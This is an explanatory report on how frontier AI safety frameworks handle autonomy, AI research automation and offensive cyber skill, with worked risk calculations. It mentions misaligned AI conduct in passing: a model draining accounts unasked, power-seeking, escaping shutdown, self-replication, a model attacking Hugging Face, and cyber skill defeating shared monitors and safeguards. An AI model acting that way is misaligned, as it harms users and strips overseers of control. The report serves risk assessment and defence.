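# Autonomy, AI research automation and offensive cyber skill: separate risk categories or multipliers of other risks?

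## What are harm domains, enabling capabilities and thresholds?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will look for severe dangers in a model and what they will do if they find them. Most developers sort these dangers into harm domains by the kind of damage, such as an attack with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. For each domain, the developer sets a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which it commits to closer assessment or stronger protection.

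Three abilities fit this scheme badly: acting for long stretches without a person's direction, doing the research that produces better AI, and breaking into computer systems. Each can do damage directly, but each is also an enabling capability, meaning that it can make harm in several other domains more likely or more severe. Some writers go further and call such an ability a risk multiplier, a factor that scales harms arising elsewhere. Developers have not settled whether to give these abilities their own categories or assess them within every other category. The choice affects what they test for and which results trigger safeguards.

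### What a framework covers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI, eleven other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks. Much of the growth came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to write one. METR, the research organisation that proposed the idea in 2023, compares the twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

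The frameworks cover a narrow set of risks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that these risks share: the model adds danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, the harm is very large, a credible path leads to it, and it happens too fast or is too irreversible to be repaired afterwards.

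Definitions of very large harm vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. The Californian statute sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. If a model carried out a cyberattack unsupervised and caused two billion dollars of property damage, the attack would meet the Californian threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

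### From threat model to residual risk

OpenAI's handling of biology illustrates the reasoning from start to finish. It begins with a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what result. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to what an AI model would have to supply, or start from an ability and ask where it might lead. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. In one of OpenAI's threat models, a person with basic technical training uses an AI model to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and terrorist attacks with such weapons become more frequent.

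The capability threshold is based on that story. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at the point where a model gives such a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI tests a version with almost no safety refusals, since an attacker would try to get round those, and asks it about every stage of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. The company treats the result as a lower bound because somebody may later find a way to get more out of the same model. If the automated tests leave doubt, its safety staff can call for slower work such as expert probing or laboratory studies.

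Most AI developers base their thresholds on capability, as a compromise between estimating risk directly and measuring the computing power used in training. Aviation regulators set risk thresholds directly, as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of data on how aircraft fail. AI developers have nothing comparable, as Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. Training compute is easy to count, but a small model can turn out dangerous and a large one harmless. The Forum acknowledges that capability is only one ingredient of risk, and that a threshold based on it can miss how people will use the system after release. This limitation matters more for a capability whose effect depends on the domain in which someone applies it.

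Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer must apply safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the risk from a capable model. For biology at the High level, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before outside release and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The higher "Critical" threshold covers abilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. At that level, the duty begins during development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

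Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and sends a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject. This process doesn't have to produce a number. Anthropic sets out its reasoning as a chain of claims. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings that, among other things, the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and the expected harm from known misalignment is low, before giving an overall assessment.

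On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met one of the upper thresholds, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was on its way, so the 2025 wording is a better guide to the structure of the next version than to its details. By November, OpenAI was describing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) a safety review of the model and its safeguards together before each move from research to internal use to public release.

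Anthropic has weakened the link between thresholds and commitments. For each threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and what the whole industry should do in another. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry column unilaterally.

### The three capabilities

Agentic autonomy is an AI system's ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. For example, a model asked to arrange a week's trip might book the trains, replace a hotel that turns out to have closed, and move a meeting to fit, all without further instructions.

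AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. It also appears in frameworks as AI R&D, ML R&D or self-improvement. For example, an engineer might ask a model to reduce a speech-recognition program's errors overnight, and by morning the model might have tried forty changes to the training method and kept the six that helped.

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. For example, a model with this skill could find that an online shop's password-reset page accepts any customer's number, then write a few lines of code to take over an account. The shop's security tester needs the same skill, and OpenAI defines its cybersecurity category to include defence as well as attack.

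These abilities overlap because autonomy is how long and how independently a system can keep doing any kind of work, including research and hacking. OpenAI includes autonomy in its description of Astra's cyber ability when it mentions that nobody guides each step.

Harm can come from misuse, where a person uses the model as a tool, or from misalignment, where the model pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. The damage may look identical in both cases. For example, a thief could ask a model to exploit a security flaw and empty a shop's customer accounts, but a model whose owner told it only to raise this month's revenue could also find the flaw and empty the accounts unasked.

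OpenAI plans different remedies for the two cases, though. Against a malicious user, it relies on refusals that hold up under trickery, on monitoring, and on giving access only to people it trusts. Vetting customers does little against a misaligned model, which can cause harm that no customer wanted. For that case, OpenAI looks for evidence that the model follows instructions and applies human values in unfamiliar situations, for reliable oversight of its actions, and for a system design that denies it the means to do damage. OpenAI also lists a simpler argument, that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. As autonomy grows, a developer loses that argument in every domain where it relied on it.

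Misalignment is one cause of loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. A model can also be misaligned without causing loss of control, for example if it pursues the wrong aim but stops when its operator switches it off.

### A separate category, or a factor in every domain

Under the separate-category approach, an enabling capability has its own threat model, tests and threshold. Microsoft does this for autonomy. According to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft's "High" level begins roughly where a model can complete general tasks that would take a person several days and can recover from complicated errors.

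The alternative is to assess the capability as a factor within every domain, with no threshold of its own. The people assessing biological risk, for example, estimate how much the capability adds to that risk and raise their overall estimate accordingly, and those assessing cyber risk do the same. Meta treats automated AI research this way. Its evaluators take into account that it might raise the model's other capabilities.

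Suppose a model can run a laboratory workflow unaided. It orders materials, sends instructions to robots in a remote laboratory, reads the results, works out why a step failed and tries again.

A developer with a separate autonomy category would treat the laboratory run as evidence of a general ability. If the model can also run a software project or manage a set of accounts for days, it crosses the autonomy threshold, and the developer tightens permissions and monitoring on all its uses, including those unrelated to biology. The biology assessors continue to test separately how much the model helps a would-be attacker.

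A developer that treats autonomy as a factor would have no such threshold. Its biology assessors would instead revisit their threat model. That threat model may have assumed an attacker with enough practical skill to do laboratory work. The AI system now supplies that skill, so more people could complete the steps to an attack. Similarly, under OpenAI's own rules, a model can reach the Critical level for biology by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat, once connected to equipment, "without human intervention". The cyber assessors would have to work out separately how the same persistence affects a network intrusion.

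The two approaches can give different results. A model that ran this one protocol well and failed at everything else would fall below a general autonomy threshold but still cross the biological one. A model that could work for a week at almost anything, but knew too little about pathogens to help with or carry out an attack, would cross only the autonomy threshold. A developer can use both approaches at once, and OpenAI partly does, since it also studies long-range autonomy as a research topic outside its main categories.

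### The Frontier Model Forum's two thresholds and three domains

In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of threshold that developers apply in sequence. "Enabling capability thresholds" mark abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. "Acceptable training or deployment thresholds" determine whether a model with such abilities can be trained further or released once safeguards are in place. This second kind concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, so it depends on how the model is released. A developer might reasonably offer a model through its own monitored service but refuse to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the model's refusals.

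The Forum uses "enabling capability" for every dangerous capability, including those that matter in only one domain. Its example, taken from Meta, is PhD-level proficiency in biology, which enables a biological attack but does little for someone who wants to shut down a bank. The rest of this report uses the term only for abilities that contribute to harm in several domains, which includes autonomy but not specialist knowledge of pathogens.

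Developers also disagree about the baseline for acceptable risk. One option is to fix the baseline at a particular date. Anthropic's framework at the time of the report used 2023 for its initial assessments. The other is to count only the risk a model adds to what is already available, as Meta does when it asks whether an outcome is "net new". A fixed baseline can penalise a careful company if its rivals go ahead anyway. Counting only added risk allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which the total risk grows because many models each add a little, even though none crosses a threshold.

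The Forum found an emerging consensus on three harm domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. It calls the third entirely novel, without historical precedents or established methods of assessment. That domain covers two different kinds of system, those that act against human intentions and those that rapidly improve themselves, for instance by automating the whole of AI research. Offensive cyber skill therefore has its own domain, while autonomy and AI research automation share one. The Forum includes self-improvement as part of a risk category partly because it could multiply other risks by shortening the time available to deal with them.

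This consensus is only partial. The Forum surveyed its own members, and it reports that each member's framework includes risks in at least two of the three domains, so a framework can omit autonomy. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. When METR compared twelve companies in December 2025, the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some companies tested for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running. A single company can also have more than one list of domains. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Its summary of the areas covered includes weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but does not list AI self-improvement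 separately.

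## How can one capability raise risk in several domains at once?

One capability can raise risk in several domains if attacks in those domains depend on the same kinds of work. Someone planning a biological attack and someone planning to shut down a power grid need different specialist knowledge, but both have to obtain resources, avoid detection and recover when something goes wrong. A model that does this work well could help both. Assessors who look at one domain at a time can therefore underestimate how much the model raises overall risk.

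### The risk formula

Safety engineers define risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take this definition from an international guide for writing safety standards, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses nearly the same one. When the harm comes from attacks, an assessor can split the likelihood into the number of attempts and the chance that each attempt gets through all its steps:

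**Risk = attempts per year × (success rate at step 1 × success rate at step 2 × …) × harm per success**

The result is the expected harm per year, an average over many possible years rather than a forecast for any one of them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. It splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each attacker makes per year, and it measures harm in dollars. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. In the paper's models, an attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses the same form, with three steps between the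 attempt and the damage.

Each success rate has to be conditional on the earlier steps. If 20% of attackers could complete one step and 20% could complete the next, multiplying the rates gives 4% for both. But if half the attackers are skilled and have a 40% chance at each step, while the other half have no chance at either, then 8% of all attackers complete both. Multiplying gives half the true figure because anyone who passed the first step must be skilled, and so has a 40% chance at the second, not 20%. Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts how likely an attacker is to succeed at a step given success at the previous one.

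### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people attempt ten biological attacks a year. Each attempt has four steps: making a workable plan, obtaining the materials, completing the laboratory work, and carrying out the attack. The steps' success rates are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.01, so one attempt in a hundred succeeds, or about one per decade on average.

A developer then releases a model with more agentic autonomy. It has no more biological knowledge than the previous model, but it can pursue suppliers for weeks and keep troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures, so the two middle success rates rise to 0.4. Because the model does so much of the work, more people try, and the number of attempts doubles.

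| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 20 |
| Making a workable plan | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obtaining the materials | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Succeeding in the laboratory | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Carrying out the attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected successes per year | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Three of the terms have doubled, so the risk is eight times as high. If each success causes a billion dollars of harm, the expected annual loss rises from $100 million to $800 million.

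A test of domain knowledge alone would miss this increase. Biology exam questions measure how much the model can help with the plan, and that success rate is 0.5 in both columns. The developer could truthfully report that the new model has no more biological knowledge than the old one. OpenAI's practice of testing every stage of making a weapon would detect the change in the middle steps, but it wouldn't show how many more people would try.

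The number of attempts is hard to estimate because it depends on people's motives and resources as well as on the model. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on a ransomware attack, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about success rates. This may be partly because a success rate can't go above 1, whereas a quantity has no upper limit.

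### Attempts, shared steps, safeguards and time

An enabling capability can increase the number of attempts by bringing in new attackers or by letting existing ones attack more often. Autonomy can do both, since one person could leave several attacks running at once. A misaligned model could also attempt attacks itself. However, new attackers may be less capable. If ten original attempts each have a 1% chance of success and ten new attempts by novices each have a 0.5% chance, the expected number of successes is 0.15, rather than the 0.2 an assessor would get by doubling the original figure.

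When two domains share a step, a model that gets better at that step can raise success rates in both. In the biological example, the model improved at finding suppliers and recovering from failed work. The same ability to recover from failures might help someone set up the equipment for a cyberattack. Success rates may not rise equally, because the step may be a serious obstacle in one domain and easy in the other. Better help changes little if most attackers already succeed at the step.

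Safeguards affect how many attackers can use the model's full abilities. Murray and colleagues assume in their cyber models that all attackers can, because people were still finding ways around the safeguards of leading AI systems. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the biological example, if a quarter of attackers get such access and the rest carry on as before, the expected number of successes is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.275 per year. If half get access, it rises to 0.45.

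An enabling capability can itself increase that share. For example, someone could use a model's offensive cyber skill to steal another model's weights and then remove its refusals. If the biology assessors had counted on those refusals, their estimate would be too low, even though neither model had become more capable in biology.

Time affects the terms in the formula, although it is not one of them. Suppose a network intrusion takes ten days and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing it each day. The intruder has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of staying hidden throughout. If automation cuts the work to two days, that chance rises to 81%, so speed alone more than doubles the success rate. Speed can also increase the harm per success if damage builds up until somebody responds.

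AI research automation can shorten the time between one model and the next. If a developer needs six months to build protections and a more capable model arrives after three, the developer may put the new model into use with safeguards designed for its predecessor. That would affect every domain in which the new model is more capable.

### Limits for each domain do not cap the total

Suppose a developer expects 0.10 severe incidents per year from biological attacks, 0.05 from cyberattacks and 0.05 from loss of control. These figures are again invented. The developer sets a limit of 0.25 for each domain and 0.30 overall.

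A more autonomous model doubles all three figures, to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Each is still under 0.25, so each team correctly reports that its domain is within its limit. But the sum has risen from 0.20 to 0.40, above the overall limit, and the developer discovers this only if someone adds up the results.

Three limits of 0.25 guarantee only that the total stays below 0.75. The developer could lower each limit to 0.10, which would keep the total under 0.30. But then a model with a biological risk of 0.15 and almost no risk elsewhere would fail, even though its total was about half the overall limit. A separate check on the total avoids this problem. It is most useful for enabling capabilities, because they can raise several figures at once, while specialist knowledge of pathogens would mostly raise one.

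The figures can be added here because they are expected numbers of incidents. Probabilities can't be added this way, because a year with incidents in two domains would be counted twice. If 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 are instead the probabilities of an incident in each domain, and the three are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 35%, which is still above 30%. If incidents tend to happen in the same years, the chance of at least one could be as low as 20%, but years with incidents would tend to have more of them.

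*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same caution to existential catastrophe, which it divides into endpoints such as human extinction and permanent human disempowerment. It explains that an analyst generally can't find the overall probability by multiplying figures for each endpoint, because the endpoints may not be independent.

The developer also needs a common unit of harm. If it only counts incidents, a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars counts the same as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Murray and colleagues convert harm into dollars, which is convenient for ransomware but leaves out much of what matters when people die.

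### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often use several safeguards at once. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, a filter checks its answers, and a monitoring system looks for suspicious accounts, and each of these safeguards fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a single shared cause, which occurs 5% of the time and makes all three safeguards fail. The chance that all three fail together is then about 5%, fifty times as high as before, even though each safeguard still performs just as well when tested alone.

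Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The calculation uses their simplest method, the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause. Beta is one half in this example. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a documentation page from an engineering software company, explains that the model assumes the common cause makes every component in the group fail and neglects cases where several components fail independently. Those cases would add only about a hundredth of a percentage point here. Assuming that every component fails is too pessimistic if the shared cause disables only some safeguards.

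Adding another safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps. Four independent safeguards would all fail together only 0.01% of the time, but four that share the weakness would still do so about 5% of the time. Reducing the overlap helps much more. If the shared cause accounted for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures, the original three would all fail together about 1.1% of the time.

Engineers look for such overlaps in a power plant by checking which components share a design, hardware, installation or maintenance. AI safeguards can overlap in similar ways. If the filter and the monitoring system use the same underlying model, one trick may get past both. If all the safeguards run on the same servers, an intruder who controls those servers may be able to switch off every safeguard. Offensive cyber skill could therefore be the common cause that defeats several safeguards.

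A single failure can also raise risk in several domains. Suppose the biology, cyber and loss-of-control teams all rely on one monitoring system. If it fails, protection weakens in all three domains simultaneously. Each team may have estimated its own residual risk correctly, but anyone who treats the three estimates as independent will underestimate the chance of several serious incidents at once.

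### Toby Ord's existential risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses influences of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) paraphrases his definition of an existential risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can make an existential catastrophe more likely or reduce our ability to respond to one. The entry *existential risk factor* in an online reference work on effective altruism also defines the opposite, an existential security factor, which makes such a catastrophe less likely.

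The part of the definition about likelihood is easy to put into symbols. If X is an existential catastrophe and F is the factor, then:

**P(X given F) > P(X without F)**

For something that comes in degrees, such as autonomy, a natural measure of its contribution is the difference between two probabilities:

**Contribution of F = P(X at the current level of F) − P(X at the lowest achievable level of F)**

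If the probability of catastrophe is 3% at a risk factor's current level and would be 2% at its lowest achievable level, the factor contributes one percentage point. An analyst can compare that contribution with the probability of a direct risk, such as an asteroid impact. A ratio is less informative, because a factor that doubles a one-in-a-million risk matters far less than one that raises a 10% risk to 15%.

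This definition is broader than that of a risk multiplier because a risk factor only has to increase the probability, not scale it. It applies only to catastrophes that permanently damage humanity's future, whereas AI developers' frameworks cover much smaller disasters, but the same reasoning works if X stands for one of those.

War between major powers shows how something can be both a direct risk and a risk factor. The forum post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) describes three ways in which rivalry between such powers could lead to an existential catastrophe. A war could cause one directly, or it could leave civilisation too weak to survive a later disaster. Even without a war, tension could make it harder for countries to cooperate against other dangers, or lead them to develop dangerous weapons faster.

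The author estimates about a 1% to 2% chance that such a war will cause an existential disaster before 2100, and warns that the estimates behind the model are not very robust. The model leaves out the effect of international tension because the author was too uncertain about it. An assessment of autonomy could easily have the same gap. Assessors can describe what an AI model might do when it acts alone, but its effects on every other domain are harder to quantify, so assessors may estimate only the direct harm.

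*A critique of the precipice* praises the mathematical treatment of how risks combine in Ord's chapter, but finds no clear method there for weighing risk factors against direct risks. It gives the example of two people who disagree about priorities. One puts AI first because it has the highest probability of causing an existential catastrophe. The other puts nuclear war first, partly because it would leave humanity more vulnerable to other risks. They could in principle settle that part of their disagreement by measuring each contribution as a difference in probability, but they would have to estimate probabilities for events that have never happened.

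### Counting the same effect twice

Double counting becomes more likely when a capability has its own category and also affects other categories. In the example with three domains, greater autonomy raised the total from 0.20 to 0.40. Suppose the developer also has an autonomy team, which correctly reports that autonomy added 0.20. If someone adds this figure to the three domain figures, the total becomes 0.60, which counts the increase twice.

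The developer should add only the harm that the other domains leave out. If an autonomous model could also cause severe incidents of a kind that none of the three teams covers, and the expected number were 0.03 per year, the correct total would be 0.43.

Within one attack, double counting instead makes the risk look too low. Suppose the success rates in the biological example already account for the chance that the police discover the plot. If an assessor then adds a separate step for avoiding the police, with a success rate of 0.5, the estimate wrongly falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Murray and colleagues sometimes leave out the step of evading defences, or set its success rate to 100%, because their other success rates already account for it.

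A subtler error is to add up the reductions in risk credited to separate safeguards. In the biological example, three doublings raised the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.8 a year, so reversing any one of them would lower it to 0.4. Suppose one team plans to limit attempts, another to control materials and a third to make the laboratory work more difficult. Each can correctly claim that its plan alone would prevent 0.4 successes a year, but these claims add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole risk.

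Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by working with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each doubling in the example would then account for a third of the increase, and the shares would add up to 100%. In their nine cyberattack scenarios, none of the four main factors (attackers, attempts, success rate and damage) was consistently the most important.

### Where multiplication misleads

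Some effects add to a risk instead of multiplying it. Suppose attackers have one method of getting into a network, which works with probability 0.2, and a model gives them a second that works equally often. If they can try both and the results are independent, their chance of getting in rises to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.36. If they have time for only one, it stays at 0.2. Murray and colleagues separate these cases in their models because an extra method is worth much less to an attacker who has to choose.

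Multiplication also fails when the starting risk is zero. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, multiplying the number of past attempts by any amount still gives zero. A model that makes such attacks possible creates a new risk, so assessors have to estimate the number of attempts from scratch. Murray and colleagues name this as a limitation of their approach.

Even when the starting risk is above zero, the effect of a capability can level off. A step that already succeeds 80% of the time can improve by at most a quarter, so a capability that doubles the success rate of a difficult step may do little for an easy one. The chance of at least one successful attack also grows more slowly than the expected number of successful attacks. In the biological example, the expected number rose eightfold, but if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in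 a year rose less than sixfold, from about 10% to 56%.

If attackers almost never complete one step, that bottleneck keeps improvements in other steps from changing the absolute risk much. Once a model solves that step, the earlier improvements suddenly matter. Assessors therefore can't assume that the next model will affect risk as much as the last one did.

A model can also make some attacks less effective. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimates Murray and colleagues gathered implied that the AI systems of late 2025 lowered the risk, possibly because unreliable tools would slow down skilled attackers. Several factors fell only a little, but multiplying them produced a large drop. The evidence is weak, since the estimates came from a language model playing cybersecurity experts, and the researchers think its overly narrow ranges explain part of the drop.

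Defenders can use the same capabilities. Suppose suppliers in the biological example use the new model to spot suspicious orders, and the authorities use it to find illegal laboratories. If this brings the two middle success rates back down to 0.2, the expected number of successes falls from 0.8 to 0.2 per year. That is still twice the original figure, because the number of attempts has doubled, but an assessor who looked only at attackers would have predicted an eightfold increase.

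Murray and colleagues leave such new defences out of their first models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They may be right for a while, but the omission makes their estimates less useful for judging long-term effects. The effect of international tension is also hard to judge because, as poppinfresh points out, it may encourage countries to develop defensive technology as well as weapons. The same capability could also lower risk in one domain and raise it in another, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine needs testing and manufacture before it protects anyone.

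## Should an enabling capability have its own threshold?

Whether a capability that raises risk in several domains should have its own threshold depends on the capability. Direct harm can justify a separate threshold for offensive cyber skill, but mostly not for general autonomy. The case for a threshold on AI research automation depends on which other domains the developer has already listed.

### The case for a separate threshold

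Some of these capabilities can cause severe harm without help from another domain. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points to NotPetya, a 2017 ransomware attack that relied largely on two exploits and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. He thinks the damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars a year if AI models made such exploits far more common and defenders couldn't keep up.

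This is a good reason to have a harm domain for attacks on computer systems, but a weaker reason to set a threshold for a skill. A developer could list the damage it fears, such as a power grid that stays down for weeks, and treat hacking as one way of causing it. The distinction between a harm and a skill matters a great deal for autonomy, since most long unsupervised tasks harm nobody, but it hardly matters for cyber, where testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network is close to testing for the danger itself.

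A separate threshold also lets a developer measure a shared ability once. One team tests how well a model handles long, complicated work, and the biology, cyber and loss-of-control teams all use the result. Karnofsky makes this argument for AI research, because a model that can do it has shown that it can solve problems, recover from failures and coordinate many steps. He would therefore consider giving priority to tests of AI research ability even if AI that speeds up its own development turned out to pose no risk.

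But one score may not carry over to every domain. Karnofsky expects models to master AI research before other kinds of research, partly because AI experiments give quick results and need little physical presence. In a biology laboratory, an experiment may take weeks to fail and someone has to handle the samples, so there is reason to doubt that a high score would predict much about a model's skill there. A common test can save each team some work, but the biology team still has to check whether the skill transfers.

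The early-warning argument is Karnofsky's main contribution to this debate. He calls a threshold a tripwire, and a developer whose protections aren't ready when a model reaches one would have to delay release or further development. He sketches six of them. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, one concerns persuasion and one concerns AI research. The last would partly stand in for research in fields such as robotics and surveillance, which may eventually need tripwires too. Karnofsky expects AI research to come first because developers have the strongest motive to train models for it. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

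OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement has a similar purpose. A model reaches it when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security by then, because it will need both at the Critical level. *Precursory Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025) proposes a refinement of tripwires that uses abilities that come before the dangerous one to make existing thresholds easier to apply.

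However, a warning is useful only if it arrives in time. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level of self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks) and keeps up that pace for several months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a developer relying on the second test would be at least three generations further on before it knew that the model had passed. OpenAI intends the first test to be the leading indicator, but Mowshowitz considers that bar very high as well. A developer that wants early warning has to set the threshold well below the dangerous level, where it will also catch many harmless models.

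Another argument is that different capabilities need different safeguards. At OpenAI's High level, cyber capability requires the same kinds of protection as biology, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company, while self-improvement requires only the security controls. Karnofsky would want more for a model that could automate AI research. He suggests security strong enough to keep out well-resourced state spies, a plan for detecting models that seek power against their developers' wishes, and possibly international coordination to prevent a dangerous race. A model's refusals are central to preventing biological misuse but do little about spies, power-seeking models or a race.

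Mowshowitz objects that sorting safeguards by category leaves gaps. He points out that OpenAI says several categories pose risks from misaligned models, yet requires protection against such models only for cyber. He asks why a model with a High rating in biology or self-improvement wouldn't have to meet the same requirement.

OpenAI's proposed treatment of long-range autonomy would close some of this gap. If an autonomous model reached the High level in any tracked category, the company would require a report on its safeguards against misalignment. This treats autonomy as a multiplier, because it would have no threshold of its own but would change what OpenAI requires in every tracked category. A developer can also organise safeguards by stage instead of by capability category, as OpenAI does in its November 2026 account. That account describes closed test environments during research, alignment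 tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

A threshold also makes someone responsible for assessing the capability. If autonomy is one factor in everyone's assessment, each team may assume that another team has looked into it. But a company can assign that responsibility without creating a separate category. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer oversees evaluation and safeguards for every domain, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the work. A separate category also doesn't guarantee that the team responsible for it will last. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains.

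OpenAI's Astra model is the best example of a separate threshold leading to action. In August 2026, internal evaluations suggested that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyber, and OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The threshold may not have been the only reason for the pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said the matter was also urgent because another of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

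### The case for treating it as a multiplier

Autonomy does no damage by itself. A model that can work unsupervised for a week is harmless if it spends the week booking train tickets. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy reflects this by relying on threats from other categories. A model has the ability if it can carry out enough steps without direction to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack.

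OpenAI says its threat models for autonomy are not yet mature enough for it to track autonomy at the top level. Mowshowitz thinks it should do so anyway, because autonomy is advancing quickly and a developer can't prepare only for dangers it has described in detail. He is right that an immature threat model is no evidence of safety, since it may only mean that nobody has worked out what could go wrong. Karnofsky also thinks AI that is better at planning, coordinating and evading oversight could create risks that are hard to predict, but he leaves these abilities on a list of possible tripwires for later.

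A threshold needs a test and a safeguard, and a developer can't choose either well for a danger it can't describe. The developer can still take general precautions that don't depend on a threshold, such as monitoring every model that works unsupervised.

General skills also tend to improve in every strong model. If the threshold is several days of unsupervised work, roughly where Microsoft places it, all the leading models may eventually cross it. It would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. OpenAI had this problem with its original four levels, and dropped "low" and "medium" because they did not affect its decisions.

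Mowshowitz agrees that every decent model would have been at least medium, but he still found the levels useful because he could place GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, at about 2.1 for cyber and 1.8 for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 4. Graded levels can show progress that isn't visible with a single threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) has since updated the announcement of its framework to add a new kind of level, the tracked capability level, in certain domains from April 2026.

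Another answer is to use harder tests. Karnofsky recommends that developers design "limit evals", the hardest tests they could realistically run and use. For biology, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a catastrophe, but no practical test would remain to show this, so Karnofsky would have the developer act as if the danger were real. A threshold that every strong model crosses can also serve as a minimum standard, if all such models should have a certain safeguard.

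Another objection is double counting, but this happens only when someone adds up the numbers, as in the earlier example where a separate figure for autonomy wrongly raised the total from 0.40 to 0.60. When thresholds only trigger safeguards, an overlap means two teams ask for the same protection, which may waste effort but doesn't exaggerate the risk.

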